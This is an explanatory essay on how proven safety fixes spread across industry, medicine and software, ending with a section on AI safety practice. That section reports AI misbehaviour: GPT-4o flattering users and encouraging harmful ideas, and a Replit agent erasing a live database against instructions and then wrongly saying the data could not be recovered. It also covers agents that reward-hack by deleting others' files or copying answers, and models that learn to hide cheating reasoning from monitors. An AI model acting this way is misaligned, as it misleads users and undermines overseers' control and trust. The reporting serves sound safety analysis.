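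A more useful figure is that only about four in ten British businesses in that survey used two-factor authentication. Nearly all businesses are small, so this mostly describes small firms, and the share was much higher among large companies. Small firms do seem to lag, even though the safeguard is often free and already built into the software they use. Someone still has to spend time setting it up, and in a firm of six people that person usually has other work to do.

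Verizon's 2025 report found ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized organisations and 39% of those at larger ones. These figures are shares of breaches, so they don't show that small firms suffer more ransomware attacks. A large company with ten breaches, four of them involving ransomware, has had more such attacks than a small firm with one. The difference may reflect which attacks are profitable against each kind of victim, or small firms may notice a breach only when their files stop opening.

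Small firms also have an advantage when they rent email and accounting software from a large provider, because the provider installs most patches for them, much as a new tractor comes with a roll bar. These firms may also have no old servers that someone could forget to patch.

### Large organisations and the machines they miss

Equifax and Change Healthcare had money and specialists, and in both cases managers had approved the missing safeguard. England's National Health Service had the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments.

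The NHS's national technology body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. But each trust managed its own computers, and the health department had no formal way to check whether the trusts had acted. Some vulnerable computers were built into scanners and other medical equipment, which hospital staff could not update without the manufacturer.

Larger organisations find it harder to patch every machine, even with careful staff. If the chance of missing each machine is 9%, the figure used earlier, a firm with two machines has an 83% chance of patching both. To have the same chance of patching all of its machines, an organisation with 1,000 would have to miss only about one in 5,000. A large organisation can therefore be far more thorough than a small one and still be more likely to leave at least one machine open to attack.

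Large and small organisations thus tend to fail at different stages of adopting a fix. Nobody at T2 knew of the danger, but an owner who had learned of it could have stopped production that same afternoon. The NHS had the knowledge but had to get hundreds of separate organisations to use it. This may also help explain why Mendeloff and colleagues found the highest death rates at small sites of medium-sized firms. At such sites the owner is often elsewhere, and the firm may still be too small to employ a safety specialist who visits.

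## How long does a proven fix take to spread, and what shortens the delay?

Even a fix that works, costs little and meets no opposition takes time to reach everyone who could use it. Some organisations adopt it at once, most wait to see how well it works for others, and a few take decades. Researchers have measured the delay in farming, medicine and software, and have tested several ways of shortening it.

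### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a graph of it looks like a stretched letter S. The simplest explanation is that people copy users they know. At first there are few users to copy, and at the end there are few people left to persuade. If u is adoption, as before, and r measures how persuasive existing users are, the rate of change is

du/dt = r × u × (1 − u).

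This is the logistic equation. It implies that the odds of adoption, u / (1 − u), grow by the same factor every year, so the time to get from one level to another is

t = (1/r) × ln(later odds / earlier odds).

Suppose ten of the 1,000 plants in the earlier example start using a fix, and r is 0.5 a year. At first, each plant using the fix would lead another to adopt it about every two years.

| Plants using the fix | Years since the first ten |
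|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 9.2 |
| 90% | 13.6 |
| 99% | 18.4 |

On the curve, adoption takes nine years to rise from 10% to 90%, whereas extending a straight line through the first five years would give an estimate of 43 years.

The equation also gives the number of accidents that faster adoption would have prevented. Without the fix, these plants had 100 accidents a year, and universal use would have prevented 90 of them. Immediate universal use would have prevented 90 × ln(1/u₀) / r more accidents than the gradual spread did, or about 830, where u₀ is the starting adoption. Doubling r would halve that number. Starting with 50 plants instead of ten would cut it to about 540, mostly because the extra 40 would influence others.

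In a classic study, the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked 259 Iowa farmers when they had first planted hybrid maize. About 10% had done so by 1933 and 40% by 1936, which implies a logistic growth rate (r) of 0.6 per year. By 1941 all but two of the farmers had adopted it, compared with the 93% that this rate predicts.

An S-shaped adoption curve doesn't prove that people were copying one another, because a steadily falling price would produce much the same shape if most buyers had a similar limit on what they would pay. A law can also force adoption on a different schedule, as when Congress set a deadline for railroads to install positive train control.

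### Why prevention spreads slowly

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) and its later editions, the American sociologist Everett Rogers collected hundreds of such studies and identified five features that help an innovation spread. A roll bar for an old tractor does badly on most of them, unlike hybrid maize, which did well on nearly all.

| Feature | Hybrid maize | Roll bar |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: it beats what people had before | About a fifth more grain | Prevents a death that few farmers would have suffered |
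| Compatibility: it fits existing habits and equipment | Farmers grow it like other maize | May not fit under branches or low roofs |
| Simplicity: it is easy to understand and use | Needs no new skills, but new seed every year | Easy to understand, awkward to find and fit |
| Trialability: people can test it on a small scale | A farmer can plant one field | A farmer has to buy the whole frame |
| Observability: others can see the results | Neighbours see the crop | Neighbours see the frame but no result |

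Rogers later argued that preventive measures spread especially slowly because their benefit is an event that does not happen. Even a large benefit can be hard for the person using the measure to notice. Suppose a measure halves deaths after surgery, from 1.5% to 0.75%. A surgeon with 200 patients a year would expect three deaths without it and one or two with it. With numbers this small, there is about a one in three chance that the first year with the measure will bring at least as many deaths as the year before. Colleagues watching that surgeon would learn little, so r in the equation would be low. If r were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the fix would take 18 years to reach half the plants instead of nine.

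### Where the 17 years comes from

People who write about medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure is an estimate from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), which did not follow any treatment from start to finish. For nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, it divided the latest rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. On average, use had risen by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, use would go from zero to 50% in 15.6 years. The rest of the 17 years is the time journals take to accept, publish and index a paper.

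Individual times vary widely around the average. At the rate it had been rising, use of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack would have taken 45 years to reach 50%, while cholesterol screening would have taken between eight and nine. Averaging the nine durations, rather than the nine speeds, would also give a longer time, about 20 years.

The straight-line assumption is another weakness, because it can overstate or understate the delay. Foot care for diabetics had reached 20% in five years, so a straight line puts it at 50% after 12.5 years. A logistic curve starting from 1% reaches 50% in about seven. For mammography, already at 70%, the curve gives a slightly longer time than the line. Balas and Boren themselves asked whether 50% was a good enough standard of success.

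The Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) repeated the estimate as "about 15 to 20 years" and described it as the lag before better treatments enter routine care. That description does not make clear that the estimate was the time for a treatment to reach half of patients.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few measured the same interval. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, and others the time from publication to a guideline. Two other estimates matched Balas and Boren's 17 years, but only by coincidence. One came from tracing the research behind advances in newborn care through four generations of cited papers, and the other measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Of the three estimates, only Balas and Boren's ended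 with use in practice.

Morris and colleagues also argue that the 17-year figure should be a range of 17 to 23 years, because one of the underlying studies put the delay before experts recommend a treatment at six to 13 years. That correction looks mistaken, because Balas and Boren calculated their last stage, from textbooks to practice, by subtracting 6.3 years for the textbook stage from the 15.6-year total. A longer textbook stage would shorten the last stage by the same amount and leave the total unchanged.

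The measured delay also depends on when you start counting. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written in 2020, discusses how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Hospitals gave the first approved doses that December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But researchers had been working on the underlying technology for decades, so the vaccine could count as one of the fastest innovations in medicine or a fairly slow one.

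### Clot-dissolving drugs

The history of one well-documented treatment is more informative than the average delay. Clot-dissolving drugs reopen the blocked artery that causes a heart attack. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues pooled the trials of these drugs published up to each year and compared the results with what experts were recommending in reviews and textbooks at the time.

A companion paper by Lau and colleagues, *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992), dates the first statistically significant benefit to 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. By 1977, after 15 trials, the result was highly significant. According to Antman's paper, as quoted in Rennie and Chalmers's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009), more than half of the experts began recommending the drugs only 13 years after the benefit could first have been shown,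 or about 1986. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit as unproven. Lau and colleagues found that very large trials in 1986 and 1988, with almost 29,000 patients between them, did not change the evidence that the drugs worked.

Morris and colleagues put the same delay at six years, apparently because they count from a published review of the evidence rather than from the year when someone could first have pooled the trials. As with infant sleeping position, nobody pooled them at the time.

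Doctors who waited for the large trials had a reasonable argument. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) warns that pooled results from small trials can be wrong. Pooled trials had suggested that magnesium injections greatly reduced deaths after a heart attack, but a trial with more than 58,000 patients then found no benefit. A doctor in 1977 could not have known whether the apparent benefit of clot-dissolving drugs was real. These drugs can also cause bleeding in the brain, which made a mistake more dangerous. Caution seems harder to defend after 1982, when a published review had pooled the trials of clot-dissolving drugs.

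Fast adoption can also do harm. Morris and colleagues note that doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Some delay is needed to test a fix properly, so a statistic that counts every year of delay as waste will overstate the loss.

A recommended treatment may still not reach patients. According to a figure used by Balas and Boren, only 20% of eligible patients received clot-dissolving drugs in 1989. One cheap way to narrow this gap is to remind doctors when they see a patient. Balas and Boren cite a pooled analysis of 33 studies in which such reminders raised the use of preventive care by 13 percentage points, with gains ranging from 6 points for cervical smears to 18 for flu vaccination.

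### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care doctors often thread a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that promoted five known precautions in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the vein in the groin and remove catheters patients no longer needed. The project gave units a checklist and a cart of supplies, and encouraged nurses to stop doctors who skipped a step.

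The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but a modest improvement would be enough to produce that drop. A unit with 300 catheter-days in a quarter and a rate of 2.7 would average 0.8 infections, so it would have none in 44% of quarters by chance. The median becomes zero once more than half of units have no infections. The fall in the average is better evidence, but the project had no comparison group.

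England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011, and its programme was easier to evaluate because units joined in four groups at different times. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *'Matching Michigan'* (2012) that the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. But infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme did nothing to prevent them. Without the staggered start, the programme would have appeared much more effective.

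*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), based partly on watching staff in 17 of the English units, concluded that the programme had transformed one unit, helped five that were already improving and changed little in the other 11. The government had been promoting nearly the same precautions since 2007, so most units had little left to learn. Many staff also saw the programme as one more order from above. In Michigan, teams from all the units met every six months and compared results, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the teams' wish to keep up with their peers may have mattered more than the checklist. Staff from the English units attended two training events and mostly ignored the later conference calls.

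Chopra and Shojania (2013), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, raise the possibility that some of the English decline in recorded infections, and perhaps some of Michigan's, came from less testing. A hospital finds an infection only if a doctor orders a blood test, and doctors who believe they have prevented infections may order fewer tests. Bion and colleagues found that units differed widely in how often they took blood samples.

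The best evidence for the Michigan method comes from a later trial, cited by Dixon-Woods and colleagues, that assigned other hospitals at random. Those using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The method probably speeds up adoption where the precautions are new to staff, but it added little in England, where adoption was already widespread.

### A checklist can be adopted without being used

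The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test in eight hospitals around the world, with 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Each hospital had a local leader for the project, the support of its managers and a visit from the researchers.

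The fall in the overall death rate, from 1.5% to 0.8%, is suspiciously large. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the precautions and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. If receiving all six were the only thing that made a difference, patients who received them would need a death rate below zero to explain the fall. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or the extra care people take when someone is studying them. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall.

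Ontario provided a larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

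Gawande, the surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, replied in a guest post on the blog The Incidental Economist. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* summarises the objections that the study may have included too few operations, the cases may have been too simple, and three months may have been too short. The first objection is partly right. Detecting a fall in deaths as small as the one observed would have taken roughly 590,000 operations, nearly three times as many as the study included. But the study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and its results rule out a reduction of more than about 20%.

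The checklist may also have saved lives even though the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was not statistically significant. If the effect was real, the checklist was saving about 250 lives a year in Ontario, and it took only a few minutes of conversation.

The study does not show whether the checklist doesn't work or surgical teams didn't use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but Lucian Leape, quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, did not believe such figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. If the same was true in Ontario, and the checklist cut deaths by 47% whenever teams completed it, total deaths would have fallen by 18%, which is just inside the range the Ontario results allow.

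After the Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed it, but did not fall among the rest. Proper use probably does not explain most of that gap, as Urbach and colleagues recognise. A team rushing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to skip the form, and that patient is also more likely to die.

Studies of adoption therefore need to measure both how many organisations have a fix and how often their staff use it properly. A hospital can meet the first measure in an afternoon by printing forms, whether or not staff use them properly. Similarly, a tractor can have a roll bar while its driver leaves the seat belt undone. Public reporting of the kind Ontario required may widen the gap between the two measures, because the staff who fill in the forms also supply the statistics.

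### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspectors can check whether an employer uses a safeguard, but their effect is hard to measure. They often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway, as with the Korean safety consultants. California's workplace regulator avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some firms in dangerous industries at random to inspect.

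*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better records, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. They found no sign that inspections harmed sales, jobs or the firms' chances of survival.

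The regulator picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from and had to find their own comparison firms, so a US Department of Labor review rated the evidence moderate. Levine's 2012 statement to a House subcommittee that the method was the "gold standard" therefore goes a little too far.

The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal regulator OSHA used to choose workplaces to inspect from 13,251 with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result just short of statistical significance. The effect of an inspection was probably larger, because inspectors reached only 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24% of the others within three years. Dividing the 3% by the 56-point difference between those shares gives a little over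 5%.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The foundation's summary, which follows the researchers' preregistered plan, gives a lower figure of 0.8. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent between about $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

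Li and Singleton (2017) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. OSHA was much more likely to inspect workplaces above a certain injury rate, so the researchers compared workplaces just above that rate with those just below it. An inspection led to about 1.6 fewer injury cases per 100 full-time workers.

None of these studies recorded which safeguards employers added after a visit. They also don't measure any improvement firms make because an inspector might come. A few older studies found no benefit from inspections, but without random selection they couldn't separate the effect of a visit from the reasons for it. Overall, there is good evidence that inspections prevent a modest share of injuries.

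### Nuclear operators inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realised that a serious accident at any plant could close all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including engineers and managers on loan from other companies. The team watches operators at work for a week or two, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and grades the plant.

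The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades for nuclear plants from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a company with a poor grade has to face its peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

Peer pressure sometimes worked only with a regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's senior management was at fault, and its leaders left soon afterwards.

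Automatic emergency shutdowns, a sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO's peer inspections probably contributed, but every nuclear company joined, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules during the same years. The inspections also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the early warning of Three Mile Island, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

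### Updates that install themselves

Persuasion, inspection and peer pressure all rely on someone deciding to adopt the fix. A default removes most of that decision, because users get the fix unless they refuse it. In a hospital example from Chopra and Shojania, once managers stock only chlorhexidine, every doctor uses it, including those who never read the evidence.

Automatic software updates are the best-studied case. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's server logs to measure how many people had the latest version of their browser three weeks after its release.

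| Browser | How updates worked | Users up to date after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Installed silently | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, then asked the user | 85% |
| Safari | Offered through Apple's general updater | 53% |
| Opera | Left most of the work to the user | 24% |

The comparison is observational, since users chose their own browsers, and Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome. But differences between users are unlikely to explain much of a gap this wide, because Opera's users were the furthest behind even though they were a small and fairly technical group.

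*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa and colleagues, 2015) followed ten popular programs on 8.4 million computers. Programs with automatic updates were patched significantly faster. Even so, when attack code for a flaw appeared, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had been patched. Automatic updating shortens the delay after a patch is ready, but some delay remains because users still have to restart programs and some computers are rarely online.

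A default also spreads mistakes quickly, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, unless the supplier releases updates in stages.

### How strong is the evidence for each method?

The table ranks the methods by how strong the evidence is that they work. Ranking them by size of effect would give a different order.

| Method | Best evidence | Apparent effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | A lottery among 13,251 workplaces and a matched comparison in California | 3–9% fewer injuries | The main lottery result just missed significance |
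| Prompts to doctors | 33 studies of preventive care | Use up 13 percentage points | Measures care given, not harm avoided |
| Automatic updates | Millions of computers, compared by type of update | 97% of users up to date in three weeks, against 24% | Users chose their own software |
| Checklists with local support | One randomised trial of the catheter programme, and several before-and-after studies | From nothing measurable to about 80% fewer infections | Results shrink when there is a comparison group |
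| Peer inspection | Improvement across one industry | Unknown | No plants without it to compare |

Prompts and automatic updates could reasonably be ranked in the opposite order. The studies of prompts were better designed, but the difference between browsers is so large that only extreme bias could explain it. A legal requirement such as Sweden's roll-bar rule would rank close to automatic updates, because no country chose at random which tractors needed roll bars, but the fall in deaths closely matched what roll bars should have achieved.

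Inspections have the best evidence but one of the smallest effects. If a fix is 90% effective and making it the default raises adoption from 50% to 97%, accidents fall by 77%, many times the improvement found in any inspection study. But a default requires a supplier who still has access to the product after selling it, or a buyer who controls what everyone in the building uses. Where neither exists, as with old tractors and small chemical plants, inspections may be the best option even though each visit prevents only a few injuries.

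## Are known AI safety techniques going unused?

An AI safety technique is a method for testing, training, monitoring or restricting an AI system so that it does less harm. Nobody has a full list of which techniques each developer uses, so the evidence comes from a few well-described incidents, from scorecards compiled mostly from public documents, and from tests of finished models.

### The update that flattered its users

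On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost anything. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement to go hungry and got it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or safety.

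OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use | No problem mentioned |
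| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None |

OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Trying an update on a few people first would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, but here it was falsely reassuring because people often like being flattered. The training had a similar flaw, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

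Tests for sycophancy already existed. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published questions that test whether a model adapts its opinions to the user's. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published more tests. One checks whether a model gives more praise to an argument or a poem when the user claims to like it. They also found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, which should have been a warning about relying on thumbs-up ratings.

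The 2023 test would probably have detected the change in GPT-4o, since it measures undeserved praise, though it was not designed for delusions or eating disorders. But detecting the problem might not have stopped the release. OpenAI used its tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block launches. If a sycophancy test had an 80% chance of detecting the problem and managers had a 50% chance of acting on a bad result, the test would have had a 40% chance of preventing the release.

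In terms of the seven stages, OpenAI had recognised the hazard and knew the remedy, but had not accepted it as part of its release process. The Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, had "an entire section" against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Its researchers were studying related problems, but their work had not reached the people who approved updates.

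The testers' doubts are weaker evidence of negligence than the missing test. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, including to remove people's clothes, according to Newswav. Users could ask Grok for an altered picture in a public post, and Grok would post the result.

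The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 1.8 million of them (41%) were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million over 11 days. The group used a broader definition that included images of men and children.

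The group estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. This corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes by the software that helped classify the images could widen that range. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the group did not examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone consented. Some of the 3 million may therefore be pictures that adults requested of themselves.

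The usual safeguard is to refuse such requests and check finished images before showing them. When OpenAI opened its DALL-E image generator to more users in July 2022, it rejected uploaded photographs containing realistic faces. That September, after improving its filters, it allowed people to edit faces. Any company launching a photo editor in 2025 could have copied either approach.

Grok evidently had no effective block of this kind. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, 16 days after the launch. X probably had the knowledge and skill to add a block earlier, since it managed to do so in 16 days, although a hurried block may be cruder than a planned one. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) also reports that X promised to stop Grok "undressing" real people only where this is illegal. This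 suggests that managers had been told about the safeguard but had not accepted it.

The best evidence on what X knew would be a dated risk assessment. Since March 2025, British law has required services like X to assess the risk of illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, is investigating whether X did so properly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, gives no finding yet. Separately, Ofcom discovered that the age checks X had installed let users see pornography in some circumstances without proving their age. X fixed this when Ofcom pointed it out.

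A block at launch would have prevented most, but not all, of the harm. If a filter had stopped 90% of 3 million images, 300,000 would still have got through. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still available on Grok's platform. X was also slow to remove pictures it had already published. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

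### The deleted database

Replit is an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and posting about the experience on X. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function.

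Software teams had for decades developed on a separate copy of the database and restricted access to the live one, but Replit had not made this standard safeguard automatic. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the deletion should never have been possible and said the company had begun separating the two databases over the weekend.

Separation would almost certainly have prevented this deletion, because an agent cannot erase a database it has no permission to change. A user might still approve a harmful change to the live version, so separation would not have prevented every accident.

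Lemkin's instruction was a much weaker safeguard than a restriction on access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured how often a model cheated on a programming task when given different instructions (results reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The model cheated in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" added to the original instructions. It cheated in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had intended. These figures come from one task and do not show that such requests make cheating worse, but they do show that an instruction may achieve little.

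As with the MOVEit flaw, whether a known fix existed depends on whose position an investigator considers. Replit is meant for people who may never have written software and might not know to keep live data separate. The company's engineers certainly knew, and they could have protected every customer at once by changing the default.

There was no independent investigation, so this account depends on what Lemkin and Masad chose to publish. We also don't know how often agents do such damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions, but nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

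### What the scorecards measure

Three regular publications each cover the safety practices of many developers. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, which describe how a company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The report reviews published evidence and does not audit companies, so it cannot confirm that they follow their frameworks.

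The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies using public documents and a questionnaire, which some companies did not answer. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D-minus. The grades cover much more than safety techniques, including how companies are governed and whether they share information, so a D does not mean that a company uses few safeguards.

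The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, comes closer to measuring adoption. It covers 30 widely used agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no public information about testing by outsiders.

If five of 30 developers publish results from testing their agents, the share that run tests could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, because the other 25 may not test or may keep their results private. If half of the developers that test also publish, the share would be about 33%.

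Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that companies may not publish safety research because it can help competitors or attackers and because writing a paper takes time. Scoring a company from its documents can also make its safety practices look better than they are. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had a clear rule against sycophancy, but an assessor reading it could not have learned that OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before each release. Ontario's hospital reports on surgical checklists had the same weakness.

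Delaney and colleagues also counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 24% were about models' internal workings. They found no papers on safety when several AI systems interact, or on limiting the damage from a model that its developer does not trust.

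Companies' incentives may explain part of this pattern. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt it. Users could see the benefit, as they could with hybrid maize. The benefit of a method for containing an untrustworthy model is harder to see, like that of a roll bar. But paper counts measure research effort rather than use, since a company may use a technique without writing about it or write about one it does not use.

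### How often AI agents cheat

Testing finished models avoids relying on what developers disclose. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of 17 such tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

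| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

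The small differences may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by chance.

Developers already know several ways to reduce cheating. They can make training tasks harder to exploit, use another AI system to look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, or tell the model during training that exploiting the task is allowed. The last method rests on the idea that a model that exploits a task with permission does not learn to break rules. Rogero reviews all three and finds gaps in each. For example, if developers punish a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

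*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether making tasks harder to exploit reduces cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to search a long log for certain records, but it found the answers in a nearby folder and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent did the work honestly. Changes like this cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before.

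The spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers use such methods unevenly. The gap between Google's models is the best clue, because teams at one company can presumably share what they know. If Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would otherwise have cheated equally often, whatever Google did differently for Neon cut cheating by 87%. The cheating rate also fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

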